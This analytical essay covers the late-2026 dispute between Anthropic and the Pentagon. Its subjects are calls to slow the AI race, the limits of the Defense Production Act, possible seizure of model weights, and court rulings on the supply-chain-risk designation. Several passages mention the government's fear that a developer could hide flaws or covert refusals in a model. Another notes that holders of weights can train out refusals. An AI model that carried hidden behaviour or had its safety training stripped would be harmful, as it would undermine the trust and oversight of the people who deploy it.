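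Amodei went further in his September essay because of the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. In January he had seen no way to persuade authoritarian governments to stop. He now proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later added that he still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, and that the United States should keep its export controls while it talked to China.

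The purpose of slowing down is to gain time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains this using a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as it can safely handle AI more capable than any it has built. Research can raise the level of capability a developer can handle safely, and restraint can limit the level it builds. A race weakens restraint and gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

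Most officials answered by pointing to China. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that on September 13, the day after Amodei published his essay, Trump called the warnings exaggerated and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also said that "we can put guardrails", but didn't explain which. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate. In August, Fortune (2026) had quoted David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science council, as saying that a regulator would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, noted that China was pursuing AI governance of its own.

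If "whoever wins AI, wins" is meant literally, the loser gets nothing, which corresponds to an enmity of 1, the setting that leaves the leader in the model the least room for precautions. But the formula also gives a reason to want a large lead. Officials who want to stay well ahead of China are protecting the lead that leaves room for precautions, though this improves safety only if they use some of that lead to take them. Johnson did want safer AI, but he wanted the companies to take the lead in building it.

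Sacks's second answer was to tell the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also said their motives were not purely altruistic, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge product-liability claims. A week later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, likewise said that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop without anyone forcing it, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026).

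Advising AI companies to slow down voluntarily is a fair challenge to those that warn of catastrophe while building as fast as they can. But the advice works especially badly in a race, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. It also seems at odds with the government's actions in February, when it punished Anthropic after the company held back, without asking permission, from two uses it considered unsafe or wrong. Officials preferred voluntary restraint to public rules for AI development, but insisted that only public rules should count for military use. These positions are consistent only if companies are free to restrain themselves until doing so limits what the military can do.

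Karpf objected to Amodei's plan from the other side. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he did not want the AI industry to police itself, least of all under the direction of the leading company. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would suit Anthropic well. The criticism applies less to Amodei's first step, since outside evaluators would make it harder for a company to exaggerate its caution.

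The evaluators also matter to a dispute among theorists over whether a race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge makes a race more dangerous. In the earlier example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 83% to 75% if neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. That would be an argument for secrecy. Later models let companies respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) likewise assumes that rivals see what a company has built only after a delay. These later assumptions are more realistic because companies continually release new models and can react to each other, so an agreement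 to slow down probably needs inspectors more than secrecy.

The administration softened its position within weeks. On September 19 Trump promised not to stifle AI but also announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response if AI systems got out of control. Kratsios called talks with China about shared risks essential, and during a Chinese state visit that month the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. On September 25, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) still said that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position. By September 30, however, Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make it binding,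 according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

China was as much a rival at the end of September as at the start, so rivalry alone cannot have ruled out these measures. The hotline is also modest evidence for the trust dilemma, since two governments that saw no benefit in restraint would have little reason to tell each other about accidents. But a hotline doesn't slow either side down, and a voluntary accord places little burden on the companies. The hotline also commits the two governments to less than their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which both agreed that humans should control one military decision, the use of those weapons.

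## Can a government force a developer to supply its models?

In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. He never issued the order, so no court has decided what the government can make an AI company do under the act. The US government can almost certainly make a developer serve it before other customers. Whether it can make the developer drop its usage policy is much less clear, and an order to retrain a model would be even harder to defend.

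### A Korean War law

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, as Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) recounts. The act originally had seven parts, called titles, and covered wages, prices and consumer credit as well as weapons. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, Congress renewed only three of the titles in 1953. It let Title II, which allowed the government to requisition property, expire.

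Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Title I gives the president two quite different powers. First, he can require a company to fill a defense order before any other, which agencies do regularly, including for software. Second, he can make a capable company accept a contract it doesn't want, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that presidents have barely used it since, though both the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

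A president can use Title I in peacetime as long as he considers an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", so a long rivalry with China could be reason enough. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists a further condition, that the material must be scarce and critical and that meeting the military's needs would otherwise cause hardship in the civilian market. But Congress attached that condition to controls on the general distribution of a material to civilians, so it probably would not protect a company that received a single order from the Pentagon.

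Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. Rozenshtein, citing Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought the company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block the order.

### The power to ask questions

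Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order that required developers of the largest models to report on their training runs, their safety tests and how they protected their models' weights. Republicans called the order overreach, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order still showed that a president was willing to apply the act to AI, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that the act does not cover AI at all.

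Demanding information is a much milder step than compelling supply, but it fits the Pentagon's worry about hidden red lines in Claude fairly well. Officials could have tried to use Title VII to require Anthropic to list the refusals it had trained into its government models and hand over the test results. They would have had to tie the questions to administering the act, and a company that had deliberately hidden a flaw might lie. The maximum fine for refusing to answer is currently $10,000. Still, a demand for information would have dealt with accidental surprises without changing who decides how Claude works.

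### Expiry on December 11

Title I is temporary, and Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times. It lapsed in October and November 2025. The latest extension, in a stopgap spending law printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. Trump signed the law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

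If the act lapses again, agencies will not be able to sign new priority contracts until Congress renews it. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, they could arguably still place priority orders under some existing priority contracts. The power to compel an AI developer expires, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a few other provisions never do. One of them allows voluntary agreements with industry, which Trump turned to in June to deal with shortages in munitions production (Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026)).

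Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned in February that Hegseth's threat could destroy bipartisan support for the act. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes them as saying that this would result in "weakening our hand in competition with China". Bipartisan support has lasted so far. In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill to extend the act to 2031, although nobody had introduced a Senate version by August.

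The House bill would also narrow Title I by letting a president use its priority powers only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Rivalry with China would no longer be enough by itself. But a president determined to compel a developer could declare a national emergency.

### Delivering an existing model first

The mildest use of Title I would be an order for an existing Claude model that left the usage policy in place and put the Pentagon ahead of all other customers. Commerce Department regulations govern such priority orders, known officially as "rated" orders. A supplier must accept them and fill them before its other business. It also may not charge more or set different terms than it would for comparable ordinary orders, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, a trade regulation website.

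The act plainly allows this, but it would not have given Hegseth much. Priority matters when something is scarce, but Anthropic can give the Pentagon a copy of a model without depriving anyone else. Computing power and engineers' time are scarcer. In a crisis, an agency might want guaranteed capacity on a developer's servers while commercial customers wait.

A priority order could also have been useful during the six months in which Trump and Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon. If the company had stopped, the government could have required it to continue on its existing terms. But Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the government had little need to compel the company.

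### Delivering it without the usage policy

Hegseth most likely wanted Claude as it was, without the contractual restrictions. Rozenshtein expects the government to argue that an unrestricted Claude is the same product, with the same weights and abilities, sold on different terms. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't offer Claude without them to anyone.

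The regulations give Anthropic some support. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a supplier may reject a priority order from a buyer who cannot or will not accept its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", as long as it treats its customers alike. Rozenshtein quotes the same wording as current in 2026. This rule seems to fit the dispute quite well, since the Pentagon had bought Claude under Anthropic's two bans for more than a year before refusing to accept the bans.

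The government could respond that "terms of sale" covers only things like price, delivery and warranty, not how buyers use a product. It could also question how "regularly established" Anthropic's policy was, since Anthropic allowed the Pentagon some uses that it denied to commercial customers, though the two bans had not changed.

A developer may reject an order "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the Commerce Department, which is part of the same administration that wants the model, could take that right away. A determined president could get around the rule, but a second department would have to act openly, and Anthropic could then challenge that department's decision in court.

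Alternatively, the government could use an allocation order, which companies must accept under the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*. They have no comparable right to turn away a buyer over terms. Rozenshtein thinks the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary arguably favors the government. Bullock thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

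The purpose of allocation seems to weaken the government's case. The Commerce Department's regulations reserve it for shortages that priority orders cannot fix, or can fix only by badly disrupting the civilian economy. Claude was not in short supply. The Pentagon already had the model and wanted to be released from a promise about how to use it. A court might still accept the statute's broad wording, but it would have to apply that wording to a problem very different from rationing a scarce material such as copper.

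If the government won, Anthropic would not have to change Claude. The Pentagon could immediately use the model for the forbidden purposes, except where the model refused.

### Retraining it without refusals

To remove those refusals, the government would need a different model. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, read Hegseth's threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety features. They called it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. But Hegseth's demand was about two contract terms, and their description fits an order to retrain Claude much better than an order to drop those terms.

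Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers products that a company does not already make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said it does. Baker thinks that if Congress had wanted such a power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it isn't. Recent Supreme Court decisions support his caution. Under the major questions doctrine, judges are reluctant to find sweeping powers in vague statutes, and the court applied the doctrine when it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The priority regulations also let a supplier reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", again unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

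The act gives the government some support, because its definition of services includes developing critical technology. The government could also argue that Anthropic already adapts models for national security customers, as with Claude Gov. A court might then see retraining as a service the company already performs but doesn't want to perform in this way. Even so, a model without its safety refusals is easier to describe as a new product than as the old model under a new contract.

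The First Amendment may also protect developers. If choosing how a model answers is expression, an order to train the model to stop refusing certain uses would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected speech, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The argument is weaker for a model that sorts intelligence files inside a classified network, because Anthropic is hardly speaking to the public there.

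Even a lawful order might give the Pentagon a model it would not want to use. Government lawyers say they fear that Anthropic could hide a flaw in a future model. Forcing the company's engineers to build the model would make that fear more reasonable.

### Apple and the FBI

The closest case, an order to write software, ended without settling the question. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14 people. The phone belonged to the attacker's employer, the county, which had agreed to the search. Apple would have had to write a special version of its operating system that let the FBI keep guessing the passcode without the phone erasing its data. Apple estimated that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

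The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work. Apple objected that the act did not allow judges to conscript a company's programmers, and that compelling it to write code violated the First Amendment. In March the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before the judge ruled on those objections.

In a related case in Brooklyn, a magistrate judge refused to make Apple unlock a phone in a drug investigation. The judge concluded, in a passage Rozenshtein quotes, that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". But that phone ran older software, which Apple could bypass without writing new code, so the ruling is better evidence about judges' dislike of stretching statutes than about whether the government can force a company to write software.

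Rozenshtein points out that a government using the Defense Production Act would start from a stronger position than the FBI did against Apple, because Congress wrote the act to compel companies. But the government would also be asking for more, since a retrained Claude could serve the whole Pentagon for any lawful purpose, while Apple's software would have opened particular phones.

The dispute ended once someone else could unlock the phone and the FBI no longer needed Apple. Similarly, people who have a model's weights can often train out its refusals without the developer's help, as users of open-weight models do. A government that could not compel Anthropic's engineers to help might therefore try to take the weights.

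### Could a president seize the weights?

The leading case on presidential seizures, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, also comes from the Korean War. In April 1952 steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared that a steel shortage would endanger American troops. He ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Neither authorized Truman's order, and Congress had decided in 1947 against letting the government seize plants to settle strikes.

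Judges today rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. He sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

- When Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither allowed nor forbidden it, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
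- When the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can rely only on his own constitutional powers minus any that Congress holds over the matter.

A Title I order for an existing model would fall in the strongest category if the court agreed that the act covers it. Title I lets the government make a company do business with it, but does not clearly authorize the government to confiscate the company's property, including a model's weights.

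Title II of the Defense Production Act once allowed the president to seize property. Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met its conditions and complained that its procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress let the title expire the following year, so a president who seized property today would have less support from the act than Truman had.

Anthropic could argue that this puts a seizure in Jackson's weakest category, because Congress created a requisition power and then gave it up. The government would probably answer that letting a law expire does not forbid what the law allowed. The war was nearly over in 1953, and Congress may have thought the power was no longer needed. On that reading, the case would fall into Jackson's middle category, the "zone of twilight". Anthropic's argument is better, because Congress has returned to the act dozens of times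 since without restoring the power, but it is not conclusive.

The government might be able to use an older law, the 1948 draft act, parts of which are still in force. It lets the president take over a plant if its owner refuses certain military orders, but it covers only articles and materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. The act may not cover Claude, because Anthropic sells Claude to the public and has offered even Claude Gov to civilian agencies.

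The government would also have to pay. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. The price would be hard to settle because Anthropic would still have its own copy of the weights, but a leak of the government's copy could destroy much of their value.

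Rivalry with China would not by itself give a president the power to force a developer to supply its models. Truman had a stronger claim to an emergency when he seized the steel mills, because American soldiers were fighting in Korea, but the Supreme Court still ruled against him. The D.C. Circuit did count the Iran war in the Pentagon's favor in April, but it was deciding whether to suspend an order that kept Anthropic's products out of the Pentagon. A court that lets the military reject a product during a war would not necessarily let it force a company to supply one.

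A seizure would also have limited value to the Pentagon. Its cloud providers already hold copies of the models Anthropic has delivered, so it would mainly gain the weights of a newer model that the company had not released to it. That model would start to fall behind as soon as a competitor released a better one, and the government would still need people who could train a successor.

### Essential and dangerous at once

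Hegseth's two threats implied that Claude was essential and dangerous. Those claims could both be true if the danger was that Anthropic might withhold the next version. If the Pentagon depended on Claude, that would be a risk, and officials could sensibly compel supply while they looked for a replacement. But Michael's memorandum described a different danger, that Anthropic might corrupt Claude itself. Forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the military would make that danger worse.

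The designation has probably made a later order harder to defend. Anthropic could argue that the national defense does not require a product that the Pentagon has formally called a risk and spent six months removing. The government could reply that its needs have changed and that a new model such as Mythos is a different product. That might persuade a court that prefers to leave military judgments to the military.

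Hegseth may not have planned to defend an order in court. Baker has observed that companies sometimes cooperate simply because the government has a power it could use, and Rozenshtein suggested at the time that legal uncertainty might be the point of the threat. The threat did not work on Anthropic, which refused two days later. By that Friday, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the idea of forcing the company to cooperate and had chosen to exclude it instead.

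## Can a government punish a developer that refuses?

Courts have partly upheld the administration's choice to exclude Anthropic instead of compelling it. Any government may stop buying from a supplier, but it goes further when it labels the supplier a danger, bars it from work it could otherwise compete for, or tells other companies to avoid it. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, because an appeals court upheld the designation under FASCSA. A federal judge in California found that most of Trump and Hegseth's other orders were illegal retaliation.

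### Laws meant for foreign suppliers

Hegseth relied on two statutes that grew out of worries about foreign technology. In 2010, the Senate committee behind Section 3252 thought "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the Pentagon open to attack. Two years later, the Pentagon's instructions to its staff described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

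Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) in December 2018, soon after it banned federal agencies from using software from the Russian company Kaspersky and equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress had named those companies in legislation, but FASCSA allowed agencies to exclude similar suppliers in the future without a new law.

The two definitions of a supply-chain risk look alike, but they differ in ways that mattered for Anthropic.

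| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | A national security system | Information technology that the act covers |
| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or its data |
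| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Milder measures | Officials must find that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

The word "adversary" suggests an enemy, but the definition in Section 3252 does not say that the enemy must be foreign. "Any person" includes an American company, but it also covers criminals and disloyal employees, so Congress may have broadened the wording without considering suppliers who openly refuse a contract term.

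The change from "subvert" to "manipulate" is harder to interpret. Subverting a system means undermining it, but manipulating a product can mean just altering how it works, as a developer does when it trains a model to refuse some requests.

Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. Sabotage and malicious code are hostile acts, and stealing data usually is too, so "otherwise manipulate" could mean something similarly hostile. But Congress attached the word "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and it could have required a bad motive for all of them. The narrower reading seems better to me only when I consider the results of the broader one.

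A phone maker that blocks unapproved apps alters how its product works and denies the user a function, yet few people would call that a threat to the supply chain. Under the broader reading, the company's main protection would be the rule that an exclusion must be necessary.

In his March memorandum, Michael extended the idea of supply chain risk from sabotage to contract terms. He wrote that Anthropic's restrictions would give the company "an operational veto", and that this "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk" in Section 3252. Neither law clearly covered a supplier that states its limits openly and offers to leave.

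Rivalry with other states contributed to Anthropic's exclusion, whatever officials were thinking in 2026, because it had already led Congress to create broad powers to exclude suppliers quickly and with few protections. Congress would probably have been more careful if it had expected the Pentagon to use those powers in a contract dispute with an American company.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in the California case. She found that the government had violated the statute it relied on, retaliated against the company for its speech, and denied it a fair chance to respond.

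To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Government lawyers did not dispute that the measures would discourage speech. They argued that negotiating a contract is not protected speech, and that a silent refusal would have worried the Pentagon just as much. Lin answered that Anthropic had been publicly debating how the government should use AI, an issue broader than one contract. She also noted that the Pentagon had accepted the two bans for two years, and that officials announced the penalties a day after Amodei criticized their demand.

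The evidence of motive is good, but the timing is less one-sided than Lin suggested. Hegseth's ultimatum came two days before Amodei's public refusal and depended on one contract term, which suggests that the refusal caused the penalties. But Michael complained in his memorandum about the company's conduct in the press, and the penalties extended to agencies that had no part in the contract.

The government usually has more freedom to react to speech by its own contractors than to speech by the general public. Lin held that this freedom did not apply because a customer cannot impose a ban on dealing with private companies. When she asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

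On fair procedure, Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier. The court had held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese company that makes sensors for vehicles, notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a "Chinese military company". Anthropic had received no such chance. Lin thought advance notice would have mattered because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's belief that it could switch Claude off during an operation.

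She then turned to Section 3252 itself and found several failures:

- **The definition.** Congress was concerned with covert acts such as hidden code. A supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.
- **Milder measures.** Hegseth stated that none was available, but nothing in the government's files showed that anyone had considered one. He sent congressional committees six identical letters that lacked the explanation the law requires.
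- **The risk assessment.** Pentagon rules assign this job to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael did it instead, while he was also negotiating with Anthropic.
- **The stated reasons.** Officials wrote their justification after Hegseth had announced the result, and later changed it. Lin compared this to the government's attempt to add a citizenship question to the census, which the Supreme Court blocked in 2019 because the official explanation did not match the evidence.

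Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that Trump's order to the agencies exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he lacked all authority to issue it. She also ruled for several agencies, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, on the claim that they had imposed unauthorized sanctions, because they had taken only interim steps.

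### What Lin left the Pentagon free to do

Lin did not require anyone to buy Claude. The Pentagon could choose another developer, end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, and use its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude from its systems. Her reasoning does not prevent the Pentagon from making "any lawful use" a condition of buying a model.

Government lawyers objected that these ordinary powers would not cover cases where another company had built Claude into a product for the Pentagon. Lin replied that Michael had not given this as a reason, and that existing rules restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. Her second answer is weaker because the rule she cited exempts ready-made commercial products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude. The rule also applies only after the government has barred or suspended a company, or begun to do so,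 which normally requires misconduct or serious performance failures.

The Pentagon did have a real problem with contractors, but it could have tried milder solutions. For example, it could have used its own contracts to bar suppliers from using models with the disputed restrictions for Pentagon work. That would have protected military systems without calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

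### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk that the act covers.

Katsas relied mainly on Claude's built-in refusals and the dispute over its use in a military operation, neither of which involves sabotage or a wish to harm the United States. The majority cared much more about whether Claude would do what the Pentagon needed than about the reasons for any failure.

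Under this reasoning, a law about supply-chain threats could apply to safety training. Katsas described how Anthropic disables certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and trains Claude on a written set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Developers regard this work as making a model safer, but the majority also saw it as evidence that a supplier could decide what the Pentagon's software would refuse to do.

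Other leading developers also train their models to refuse requests, so the same argument could apply to them. Anthropic stood out because of the dispute over its contract. A developer that accepts the Pentagon's terms is probably safe for now, but more because it agrees with the Pentagon than because its technology is different.

CCIA, a trade group for computer and communications companies that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had other threats in mind. Legislative history cannot override clear wording, but "manipulate" is not clear enough to settle the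 case by itself.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair opportunity to object. FASCSA normally requires that opportunity before the decision, so the Pentagon needed the exception for urgent cases.

The claim of urgency is the least convincing part of the government's case. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the judges in May that the Pentagon had not used a milder measure because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But the six-month phase-out and Michael's contract email on the day of the notice suggest there was little hurry. Even if officials wanted to stop new purchases at once and remove existing software slowly, giving Anthropic a few days to respond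 would have done little harm.

On free speech, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting more AI regulation. That answers only part of Lin's finding. She had concluded that officials were punishing the company for publicly criticizing them during the negotiations, which is different from punishing it for its views on regulation.

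Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not fit FASCSA's definition of a supply-chain risk. She had called Hegseth's decision "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, and Trump appointed the two judges in the majority, so the court did not divide by party. If Henderson is right, the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude but could not use this law to exclude it.

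### How both rulings can stand

The two courts were judging different government actions under different laws. Lin had no power to review the FASCSA designation because Congress gave that job to the D.C. Circuit alone, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. A company has 60 days after notice to file in the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

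| What the government ordered | Legal basis | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| No Claude in the Pentagon's supply chain | FASCSA | D.C. Circuit upheld it |
| No Anthropic products in national security systems | Section 3252 | Lin found it unlawful |
| No Anthropic products at any federal agency | Trump's order | Lin found it unlawful retaliation |
| No business of any kind between military contractors and Anthropic | Hegseth's post | Lin found it unlawful, and the government did not defend it |

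Contractors and civilian agencies can therefore still use Claude outside Pentagon work. Lin's ruling changes little for the Pentagon, because the FASCSA designation achieves most of what the Section 3252 designation was meant to achieve.

The difference between the statutes explains why only one designation could survive. A court can conclude that Anthropic is not an "adversary" but is a "person" who might "manipulate" a product. The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile, because Hegseth made both designations on March 3 and officials defended both with Michael's reasoning. He is unlikely to have issued one to punish speech and the other only because of a contract term.

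He may well have had both motives. In that case, the legal question is whether he would have excluded Anthropic if it had refused quietly. The February 24 ultimatum suggests he would have excluded it from Pentagon work. It is weaker evidence that the wider penalties would have followed, although he threatened some of those too. The D.C. Circuit's result is therefore easier to defend for the narrow exclusion it reviewed than it would be for everything the government did.

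### How far judges deferred

Judges usually give officials some benefit of the doubt on national security, partly because officials have information and expertise that courts lack. Lin and the D.C. Circuit both accepted this principle but applied it very differently.

When Lin temporarily suspended the government's measures in March, the government appealed but did not ask for an emergency order to restore them. It obeyed her ruling for five months. In August she pointed out that it had still not identified any harm from doing so, and refused its request for another week's delay.

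The D.C. Circuit was more cautious in April. The judges said the case raised "novel and difficult questions" about what counts as a supply-chain risk and as urgent, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that money could not repair, but they did not want to make the Pentagon "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during a war.

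That concern was reasonable, although Lin's March order had shown that a court could suspend a designation without making the Pentagon buy anything. In April, the judges decided only that the designation should remain in force while they considered whether it was legal. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called that decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported.

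At the hearing in May, Katsas set aside the government's angry language and its claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off remotely, but he thought a simpler concern remained, that "the model is unpredictable." Unpredictability is a good reason for a court to hesitate before telling a military what software is safe. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models, so it is a poor reason to exclude only one developer. Swingle defended the different treatment on grounds of trust, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines".

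Lin was willing to defer to the Pentagon's predictions, but she wanted some concrete reason to suspect sabotage and found none. She relied on a 2010 Supreme Court decision that national security does not excuse judges from protecting constitutional rights. Thayer, who otherwise criticized her ruling, agreed that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

Judges have good reason to defer to officials on whether a language model will fail in combat, because they cannot easily tell. They have less reason to defer on whether officials punished a critic, since the evidence consists of emails, public statements and dates, which judges are much better placed to assess. A court could accept everything Hegseth believed about the risks of Claude and still examine his motives closely.

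The war in Iran mattered less after the April order. When Katsas summarized the majority's reasons in September, he did not rely on the fighting. Those reasons would apply equally in peacetime, including during a long rivalry with China. The Pentagon would not need to show that China was catching up, or even mention it.

### The appeals still to come

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company as arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also says that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's ruling.

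The conflict with Lin's ruling does not require the D.C. Circuit to change its decision, because a trial judge in California cannot bind it. The conflict with the court's own decisions may matter more. One of them, the Hesai ruling, was five weeks old when the court decided against Anthropic. The Pentagon can answer that FASCSA expressly allows it to delay notice in urgent cases. The full court would then have to decide how much proof of urgency to require.

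Morse based the prediction of a rehearing on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. If the court grants it, that would ordinarily cancel the September judgment, but the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude would remain in force unless the judges also suspended it.

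In California, the government's appeal against the March order has been before the Ninth Circuit since April 2, but the court agreed to both sides' request to wait for the D.C. Circuit. The day after Lin's final ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal that ruling too. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation and the D.C. Circuit kept its September ruling, the two appeals courts would disagree about why Hegseth acted against the same company on the same day. The Supreme Court often takes cases to settle such disagreements, though it could avoid this one by treating the two statutes separately.

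## What terms are other developers accepting, and what rules are forming?

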